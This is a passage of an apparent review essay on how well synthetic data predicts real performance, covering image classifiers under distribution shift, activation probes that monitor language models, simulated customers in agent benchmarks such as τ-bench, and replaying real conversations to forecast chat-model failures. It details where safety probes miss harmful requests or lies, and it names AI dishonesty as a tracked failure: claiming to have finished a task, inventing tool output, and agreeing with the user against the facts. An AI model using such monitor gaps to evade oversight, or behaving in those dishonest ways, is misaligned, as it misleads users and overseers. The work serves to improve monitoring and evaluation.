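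Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on the original data had no reliable linear relationship with accuracy on the new data. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models that had been 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When they added independent random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, r² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise was correlated across pixels in the same way as the images. Changing the fine statistics of an image can therefore be enough to weaken this relationship, and generated images may well differ from photographs in this way.

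Pretraining can also change which line a network follows. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife camera images. Odunlami and colleagues trained all 90 of their networks from scratch, so a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network can't assume it falls on their line.

### A ranking without a level

Suppose the synthetic and real errors of many networks follow a two-dimensional bell curve with an r² of 0.92, the best value among the four generators. The synthetic test then ranks two randomly picked networks correctly about 91% of the time. But real errors still scatter around the best-fit line with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.92), or about 28%, of their overall standard deviation. If that overall standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the 95% interval around a single network's predicted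 real error extends about 5.5 points either way.

But developers rarely choose between random networks. The final candidates have usually all done well, with similar synthetic errors. If two of them differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the synthetic test ranks them correctly only about 59% of the time.

A correlation also doesn't measure the level of real error. If three networks have synthetic errors of 1%, 2% and 3%, r² is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect whether their real errors are 2%, 3% and 4% or 20%, 30% and 40%.

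The fitted lines differ in level from one shift to another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the slopes and intercepts for several shifts, four of which start from CIFAR-10 and have an r² of at least 0.97. By these four lines, a model with an error of 5% on the original test set has an error of about 12% on one rebuilt test set, 16% on another, 13% on images with artificial fog and 17% on images with artificial snow. A developer who knew only that the points lie on some line couldn't choose among these values. Fitting the line requires labelled samples from the shifted distribution, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out.

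Baek and colleagues estimated the line from unlabelled inputs. They counted how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, first on the original data and then on the shifted data. Where accuracies followed a line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The developer can therefore fit the agreement line without labels and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. On data sets where the pattern held, the predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. For the tissue samples, agreement was as irregular as accuracy (r² of 0.23 and 0.26), which would warn the developer that the accuracies might not follow a line.

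This is the most useful shortcut for a team with unlabelled photographs, but it is an observed pattern and isn't guaranteed to hold. It holds for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier, and even for neural networks the two lines don't always coincide. On one of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, the agreement line maps an original accuracy of 95% to 88%, while the accuracy line maps it to 84%. Networks may also agree on inputs outside the synthetic support because they make the same mistake.

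### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Models with the same test score can behave very differently on shifted data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first implies that 23% of the population is infected at once at the peak, and the second implies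 40%. In their own simulations, they found fitted models whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed between copies. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
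| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavy motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. A copy's score on the standard test also did little to predict its score on any of the four kinds of altered image, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. On ObjectNet the copies had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Two copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. A larger network, pretrained on far more data, was more accurate but still underspecified. The standard deviation of its accuracy across copies was 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

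D'Amour and colleagues found the same weakness in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. They fine-tuned ten copies of one network, and the copies differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.

These results are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found, which describe models ranging from poor to excellent. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with practically identical scores, so a line could not predict the differences between them. A team that retrains one architecture on generated images until the synthetic error stops falling will also get models with practically identical scores, and the random seed may determine how well its network handles photographs.

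### Where better scores go with worse results

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data under these conditions.

The choice of benchmarks may have made the line look more dependable than it is. A spurious feature, such as a snowy background that usually accompanies one kind of animal, helps a classifier while the association lasts and harms it when the association changes. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that the line disappears under those conditions.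 Most leading benchmarks still show the line, which suggests that they lack harmful shifts of this kind. The paper recommends looking for data in which an event such as a pandemic has changed the associations.

A line can also hold on average while failing for most cases. Suppose model A scores higher than model B on the original test. On three quarters of the shifted cases, A is right 70% of the time and B 72%. On the remaining quarter, A is right 90% of the time and B 60%. A's accuracy over all the shifted cases is then 75% and B's is 69%, although B is more accurate on most of them.

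In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which shifted cases each model got right. An algorithm then selected a fixed number of cases to minimize the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the selected cases. To avoid a result that held only for the models used in the search, they measured the final correlation on other models. The table lists the largest subsets for which they report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

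| Shifted data | All cases | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

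For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all cases and −0.60 on the subset. It stayed positive on randomly chosen subsets and was weakly positive on subsets of the most frequently misclassified cases, so the algorithm was not simply picking out difficult or mislabelled images.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations don't establish this, though it is possible. At a correlation of −0.3, original accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, and at −0.6 for 36%, so the best model on average may well be a middling one there. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive correlation as often an artefact of pooling different cases, but in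 the published abstract they write only that it can be one.

In the wildlife photographs, the training images and the easy cases show animals such as bobcats in daylight, centered in the frame. The selected subset contains animals partly hidden from view and images from infrared cameras. A generator given a short prompt may seldom produce pictures like these. The r² of 0.92 for Qwen-Image is computed over all the photographs of cats and bears, so it could hide a similar subset. The selection algorithm can't search for such a subset without the correct label of every photograph.

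## Language-model monitors trained on generated conversations

Developers also use generated conversations to train the classifiers that monitor language models. A generator given a short prompt can leave out some kinds of conversation, just as it can leave out some kinds of photograph. These gaps are easier to study in text than in images because researchers can name the kinds of conversation and remove them one at a time.

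### How an activation probe works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the activations at one layer to flag, for example, conversations that could lead to serious harm. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages the sums over the conversation to get a score. Other probes use a weighted average, so some tokens count for more. The developer chooses a threshold, and the probe flags every conversation that scores above it.

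A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the language model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations per token at each layer. They estimate that a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 140 billion for a second copy of the model used as a monitor.

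Developers have few labelled examples of the rare and dangerous behaviour they most want to catch, so they usually have another language model write the training data. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages that people might send in each. The messages came in four languages and varied in length and tone. When the team had earlier asked for messages directly, GPT-4o relied too much on telltale words.

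### From generated messages to outside data

Studies of probes usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On held-out generated messages, the probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an AUROC above 0.99. On six outside data sets, including medical records and chatbot conversations, their average AUROC was about 0.916. The share of high-stakes and low-stakes pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from less than 1% to about 8%. AUROC also does not measure a monitor's performance at a particular threshold. At a threshold where the best probe flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones.

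GPT-4o labelled both the generated messages and the outside data, so the labelling rule was roughly the same and the drop mainly reflects the change in inputs. This also means that the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. When the researchers labelled 20 conversations from each outside data set by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 87% and with each other on 78%. They had also removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which a deployed monitor would have to classify. One of the six data sets, ToolACE, is itself synthetic.

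### Three concepts and fourteen evaluation sets

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examined which concepts a probe can learn from generated conversations. The probes used activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The fourteen evaluation sets contain 6,462 conversations, with four sets for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction following. Each of those six covers a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question again.

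Four language models wrote the training conversations from two prompts. The general prompt gave a definition of the concept and one example, and the detailed prompt also described each kind of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size. To estimate the best score this type of probe could reach, Checkervarty also trained it on the evaluation data and scored it on held-out parts. The table gives the mean AUROC across the four language models at 590 conversations.

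| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The low scores for instruction following can't be due to the activations or the design of the probe, because the ceiling is 0.98. The generated conversations lacked something the real ones had. Generating more conversations did not reliably help. With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator and the general prompt, the score fell from 0.78 at 80 conversations to 0.71 at 590. It rose with the other three generators, but never above 0.79.

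Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on labelled conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets. A team without real data could not do this, so its probes might perform worse.

### Whether one kind of conversation covers the others

Checkervarty's transfer test trains a probe on one kind of conversation, such as needless refusals, and scores it on the other kinds. The study ran this test within the generated data and within a separate sample of real data from the same sources as the evaluation sets. It also scored the probes on the evaluation sets. The table gives the median AUROCs.

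| Concept | Trained on generated, tested on other generated kinds | Trained on generated, tested on evaluation sets | Trained on real, tested on other real kinds | Trained on real, tested on evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

A probe for high-stakes situations trained only on generated conversations between doctors and patients ranked conversations of the other three generated kinds almost perfectly. But for instruction following, a probe trained only on real refusals performed close to chance on every other kind.

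When a probe is trained on one kind of data at a time, instruction following is not much harder to learn than high-stakes situations or harmful replies. With generated data of the right kind, an instruction probe made half of its eventual gain after a median of 11 conversations, compared with 7 for each of the other two concepts. With all the kinds mixed together, it needed 117 conversations, compared with 8 for high-stakes situations and 18 for harmful replies. An instruction probe evidently learns little about any one kind of failure from most conversations in the mixture.

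The transfer score is higher on generated data than on real data for all three concepts, by 0.11, 0.11 and 0.21. On the evaluation sets, the scores of probes trained on generated data drop by 0.13 to 0.18, while those of probes trained on real data hardly change. The two types then score about the same for harmful replies and instruction following, and probes trained on real data score higher for high-stakes situations. The higher transfer scores therefore reflect an easier test and don't show that generated conversations produce probes that generalise better. The generated test may be easier because each generator repeats certain phrasing with a label across all the kinds of text it writes, but Checkervarty does not test this explanation.

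The three concepts keep the same order in every column, so the generated test ranks them correctly but overstates the scores. Similarly, image classifiers' error on synthetic data predicted the ranking of their real errors but not the level.

The overstatement matters for planning. Checkervarty proposes a rule for how many times more data a mixed set needs than a set of the right kind alone:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

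Here K is the number of kinds and T is the transfer score. If one kind fully covers the others, T is 1 and so is the multiplier. If it gives no information about them, T is 0.5 and the multiplier is K. For instruction following, K is 6, so the generated transfer score of 0.80 gives a multiplier of 3. Checkervarty measured a median multiplier of 6.3 on generated data and 4.7 on real data. Both exceed 3, so a developer who relied on the generated transfer score would have produced too few conversations.

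### Missing kinds without disjoint supports

These results are evidence that generated data lack some kinds of conversation, but they don't prove that real and generated conversations have disjoint supports. A language model assigns every next token a positive probability, so unless its developer discards the unlikely tokens, it could generate any conversation up to its length limit, and the uncovered mass would be zero. But the density ratio could still be enormous, as with the ten temperature loggers that share a sensor, and 590 conversations generated from a short prompt may contain no example of an important kind.

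Even when the training conversations were of the right kind, probes trained on generated ones performed worse than probes trained on real ones. As more conversations were added, the probes trained on real ones levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated ones levelled off at 0.95 for high-stakes situations, 0.96 for harmful replies and 0.84 for instruction following. The generator's instructions specified what to write, but its conversations were still written differently from those in the real sources.

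A developer can only run the transfer test on kinds that someone has listed, so the test leaves out any kind that nobody has thought of, as do attempts to estimate the uncovered mass. Checkervarty wrote the descriptions in the detailed prompt from knowledge of the evaluation sets, which a developer of a new product would not have.

The evaluation sets also differ from live traffic. Many pair two replies to the same message, and some replies are templates or were written by a language model. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes sets. For the other two concepts, two language models had to agree with the intended label, and Checkervarty reports that 30–40% of those conversations were checked by hand. The scores are good evidence of how well probes transfer between these collections, but weaker evidence of how often a monitor would err in use.

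Checkervarty cites a related study by Kirch and colleagues (2026), which found that the effect of the data-generation method varied greatly across behaviours. This fits the contrast between high-stakes situations and instruction following.

### New kinds of lies and new sources of prompts

A probe can do worse than chance on a kind of data missing from its training set. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. A language model wrote the statements about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and the statements about ethics came from an existing data set. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and probes trained on any of these five kinds worked well on the other four.

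The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie absent from their training data. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained only on this second kind did well on it but scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Ordinary training therefore produced something close to the adversarial classifier of Theorem 4. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them, so the earlier failures came from missing kinds of data.

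Similar drops occur without a purpose-built generator. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public data sets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. When prompts from every data set appeared in both training and testing, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one data set at a time, the AUROC was 0.912. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

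These two scores nearly match those McKenzie and colleagues got on generated and outside data, so the loss in their study may come as much from the change of source as from the use of a generator. In Fomin's collection, several data sets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the source. A classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time.

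*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports still larger losses with probes trained on one harmless and one malicious data set. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets. On two new malicious collections, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts, depending on the language model and the training data. They passed between 79% and 95% of the prompts in a new harmless set as harmless. These figures aren't comparable with an AUROC because they depend on a fixed threshold, and some of the missed prompts may have scored below it but above the harmless ones.

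### Probes in a deployed product

Google has put probes into public versions of its Gemini model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them. The training data combined model-generated conversations, examples selected by security experts, and real user traffic with personal details removed.

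One probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attack requests and 88% of those in very long prompts. When the researchers added long prompts to its training data, it missed only 1.3% of the attack requests in long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

They also found a less resource-intensive remedy, a redesigned probe that scores short stretches of text separately and takes the highest score. It missed only 3.0% of the long requests, although it had trained on short prompts alone. The design assumes that a harmful passage is harmful however much text surrounds it. This assumption lets the probe handle long prompts, just as structural assumptions let other classifiers handle combinations of features missing from their training data. Labelled long prompts confirmed that it worked here.

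The choice of random seed also mattered. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data. A probe trained with another seed often did much better on the test data, which came from different distributions. Good results on familiar data did not show which probe would do best on new data, as was also true for the copies of one image classifier that varied on altered images.

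Real traffic is more useful for measuring false alarms than missed attacks. Nearly all of it is harmless, so a developer can run a probe on a random sample and count the flags. Kramár and colleagues took their training traffic from one Google product and some of their test data from another, and the probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. Attacks are too rare for a random sample to contain many, so the researchers measured miss rates on requests that experts had selected and on others they built from those requests. These rates may not hold for kinds of attack that neither group thought to include.

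## Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

A monitor classifies finished conversations, so a developer can test it on stored text, but an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, needs someone to talk to during a test. Developers usually have a second language model play the customer. That model is then the generator of the synthetic data, and the data covers real use only if the simulated customers behave in all the ways that real customers do.

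### How τ-bench scores an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, the customer model has a hidden instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has the shop's written policy and 15 tools for reading and changing its database. The customer model has its instruction and the conversation so far, and writes one reply at a time until it ends the conversation.

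A program then compares the final database with the only correct one. To pass this task, the agent must have returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and its messages must contain the two amounts that Mei Davis wanted to know. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks, but its chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts was about 25%.

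The check works only if each instruction has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity, so the test excludes by design a customer who has not decided how to pay.

### From single inputs to whole conversations

The score is a success rate, so one minus the score is a failure rate, which corresponds to a classifier's error. Unlike a classifier, an agent has no fixed distribution of inputs, because each customer reply depends on what the agent has just written. P and Q must therefore give the probabilities of whole conversations between one particular agent and its real or simulated customers. With that change, the earlier bound on real error also applies to failure rates, and the uncovered mass is the share of real conversations that the simulator can't produce. Coverage shrinks as conversations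 get longer. If 5% of real replies at every turn are of a kind that the simulator never writes, only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of real conversations with eight customer turns are covered. Like the adversarial classifier, an agent can get a perfect score in simulation and still fail when a real customer does something the simulated customers never do, such as refusing to give an order number.

### People and 31 simulators on the same tasks

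Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They gave 31 language models the same role, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Their User-Sim Index scores each simulator from 0 to 100 by averaging six parts. Four compare behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares survey answers about the agent.

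For each behaviour, the index takes people's rate and the simulator's rate, and divides twice the smaller by their sum. People used a polite expression such as "please" in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or 48 points out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7 (92.9 in the paper's main table). Even a score of 100 would not establish coverage, because a simulator can match people's average rates and still never produce some kinds of conversation.

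| Share of customer turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when the agent asked for them and took eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, took three. In another, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that reservation.

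The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, so an agent's low score with a simulator doesn't by itself show that the simulator is realistic.

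The database check is also flawed. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some participants may have been mistaken, but making the simulator more realistic would not resolve these disagreements.

### Results by country and dialect

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

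They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose tasks for them, they ran every shop task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on these 18 tasks is therefore 50%. With US participants, the agent completed 45.2% of the tasks. It did better than predicted on the hardest tasks (30.8% instead of 0%) and worse on moderate ones (39.0% instead of 60%).

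The table gives the agent's success rate for each group and the average gap, across the six levels, between that rate and the simulated rate. The US groups are White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
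| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The overall rate for speakers of Standard American English almost equals the simulated 50%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The poorer match for speakers of African American English is well supported, since each US group has at least 100 participants. The other groups have about 40 people each, or roughly 27 conversations per level, so chance alone could produce an average gap of about 8 points even with a perfect simulator. The evidence of a poorer match is therefore weaker for Indian participants, whose gap is 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

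### Whether simulated scores are too high or too low

Zhou and colleagues found mostly inflated scores, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Without the hardest level, the simulated average in the second study rises to 60%, but the rate with US participants rises only to about 48%. This 12-point overestimate is close to the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulator in the first study. The hardest tasks make up a sixth of the selection and narrow the gap between the two averages. They probably have less weight in the full set of shop tasks, where the simulated average was about 68%.

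The underestimate on the hardest tasks may also be partly an artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by the simulated results. A task with a true success rate of 31% fails five times in a row 16% of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks may have scored 0% by chance. This doesn't explain the overestimate on moderate tasks. The average over all shop tasks was 68%, so a task's score of 60% is more likely to be too low by chance than too high, and repeating the simulation should give a higher rate, not 39%.

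The two studies also used different agents, and the direction of the error depends on the simulator, as the four specialised models show.

### Absent behaviour and rare behaviour

Running more simulated conversations can make up for behaviour that is too rare in the simulation, but not for behaviour that is absent from it. Neither study reports how much of its gap comes from each, but the behaviour rates give some indication.

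Very short replies are rare in simulation but not absent. A modest shortage in single replies still becomes extreme over a conversation. Suppose a conversation has eight customer turns, and whether one is short doesn't depend on the others. At the rates in the table, 42% of conversations with human customers would contain at least three short replies, compared with about one in 19,000 with GPT-4o as the customer. A run of all 165 tasks with GPT-4o would have less than a 1% chance of including such a conversation.

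In a smaller test on 50 tasks, clarifying questions such as "what do you mean?" made up 0.8% of people's turns and 0.0% of GPT-5-mini's. But if those 50 conversations had 350 customer turns, a true rate of up to about 0.9% could have produced none. When Zhou and colleagues then told the model to ask such questions, reveal information gradually and push back, the rate rose to 1.0%, so a different prompt could produce the behaviour. The same prompt also raised expressions of uncertainty from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and lowered the User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6.

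Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that the τ-bench customer is designed to end the conversation only once it has achieved its goal, so it can't decline that goal and walk away. The human studies do little to fill this gap, because their participants were also assigned goals, and Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which people played the role badly. The 63.6% is therefore a success rate with cooperative volunteers, and customers who give up could lower it further.

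Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a point and compared its next reply with the customer's. A language model classified both replies. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. For example, where a real customer wrote "busy", the simulator asked about the price.

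Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested nearly restored the overall rate of resistance among non-buyers, but it also made simulated buyers too reluctant. Matching the overall amount of resistance therefore isn't enough if the wrong customers resist. Neither generating more of these conversations nor reweighting them by their overall rate of resistance would correct this.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of a chatbot on coding and writing tasks. They sorted descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the simulator, the clusters that real users dominated featured terse, businesslike messages and direct orders. The researchers call behaviour "missed" when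 real users dominate its cluster, even if some simulated users also appear in it. One of their measures would be infinite if a cluster contained real users but no simulated ones, so they added a small amount to every count to keep it finite. As a result, neither the "missed" label nor the published scores separate absent behaviour from rare behaviour.

On this evidence, the measured differences are mostly ones of frequency, while the clearest absences come from the instructions that testers write.

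### Attempts at more faithful simulators

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, extracted 7,275 profiles from real chatbot conversations. Each profile contains instructions such as "Avoid using terminal punctuation", often with examples from the person's own messages. Simulated users matched the real ones in 45.3% of cases with profiles and 24.2% without, according to a language model that compared them on five aspects of behaviour. Zhu and colleagues then ran τ-bench with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table gives the agent's success rates.

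| Simulator | Airline, no profile | Airline, profile | Shop, no profile | Shop, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.0% | 46.0% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 44.7% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3-70b | 54.0% | 44.0% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.0% | 45.3% | 63.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.0% | 49.3% | 72.8% | 76.3% |

Profiles lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.2 points for the airline and 3.5 for the shop. The effects vary so much between simulators that each average drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the drops may be due to chance. The individual failures are more informative. In one, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. The choice of simulator matters more than the profiles. Without profiles, the same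 agent's success rate in the shop ranged from 50.9% to 77.2% depending on the simulator.

An equal mixture of two simulators covers all the behaviour that either one covers, and its density ratio is at most twice that of either one. Mehri and colleagues found that mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced their measure of the gap between simulated and real users on coding tasks from 0.246 to 0.226, while two groups of real users differed by 0.028. A mixture still lacks any behaviour that both simulators lack, and many of the 24 simulators behaved alike.

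Developers can also train simulators for realism. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a customer simulator that learns from a language model's scores. The paper also uses some of the same scoring rules to evaluate the simulator, so a good result may partly reflect training on those rules rather than realism. Google Research's *ConvApparel* offers independent data for comparison. It contains conversations in which people were randomly assigned a helpful or a deliberately unhelpful shopping agent, so developers can check whether simulated customers become annoyed when real ones do.

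### What simulators are good for

Simulators make it affordable to repeat a test. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, eight attempts at each of the 165 tasks would take about 200 hours of people's time per agent, and the developer would have to pay for those hours again after each change to the agent. A simulator can run the same instructions overnight. Simulators are also good at exposing the agent's own mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people.

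A simulated test may also rank agents correctly even when its scores are inaccurate, as synthetic tests of image classifiers did. But each human study used only one agent, so neither shows whether simulated customers would produce the same ranking as real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

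## Forecasting a chat model's failures by replaying real conversations

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can have the next model answer messages that real people sent to the current one before releasing it, so the developer does not need a language model to imitate users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI uses this method, which they call deployment simulation, with ChatGPT.

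Here P is the distribution of conversations that people will have with the new model, and Q is the distribution of old openings followed by the new model's replies. Because real people wrote the openings, Q misses only what people never sent to the old model and what the developer left out of the sample.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
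2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Give a grader, itself a language model, fixed instructions for each kind of failure, and count how often it flags one. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the grader flags 50 of 200,000 new replies as hateful, for example, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 replies.

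Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool. Comparing the forecast with the live rate after release can't reveal failures that the grader misses, because they are absent from both.

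### Two simpler forecasts

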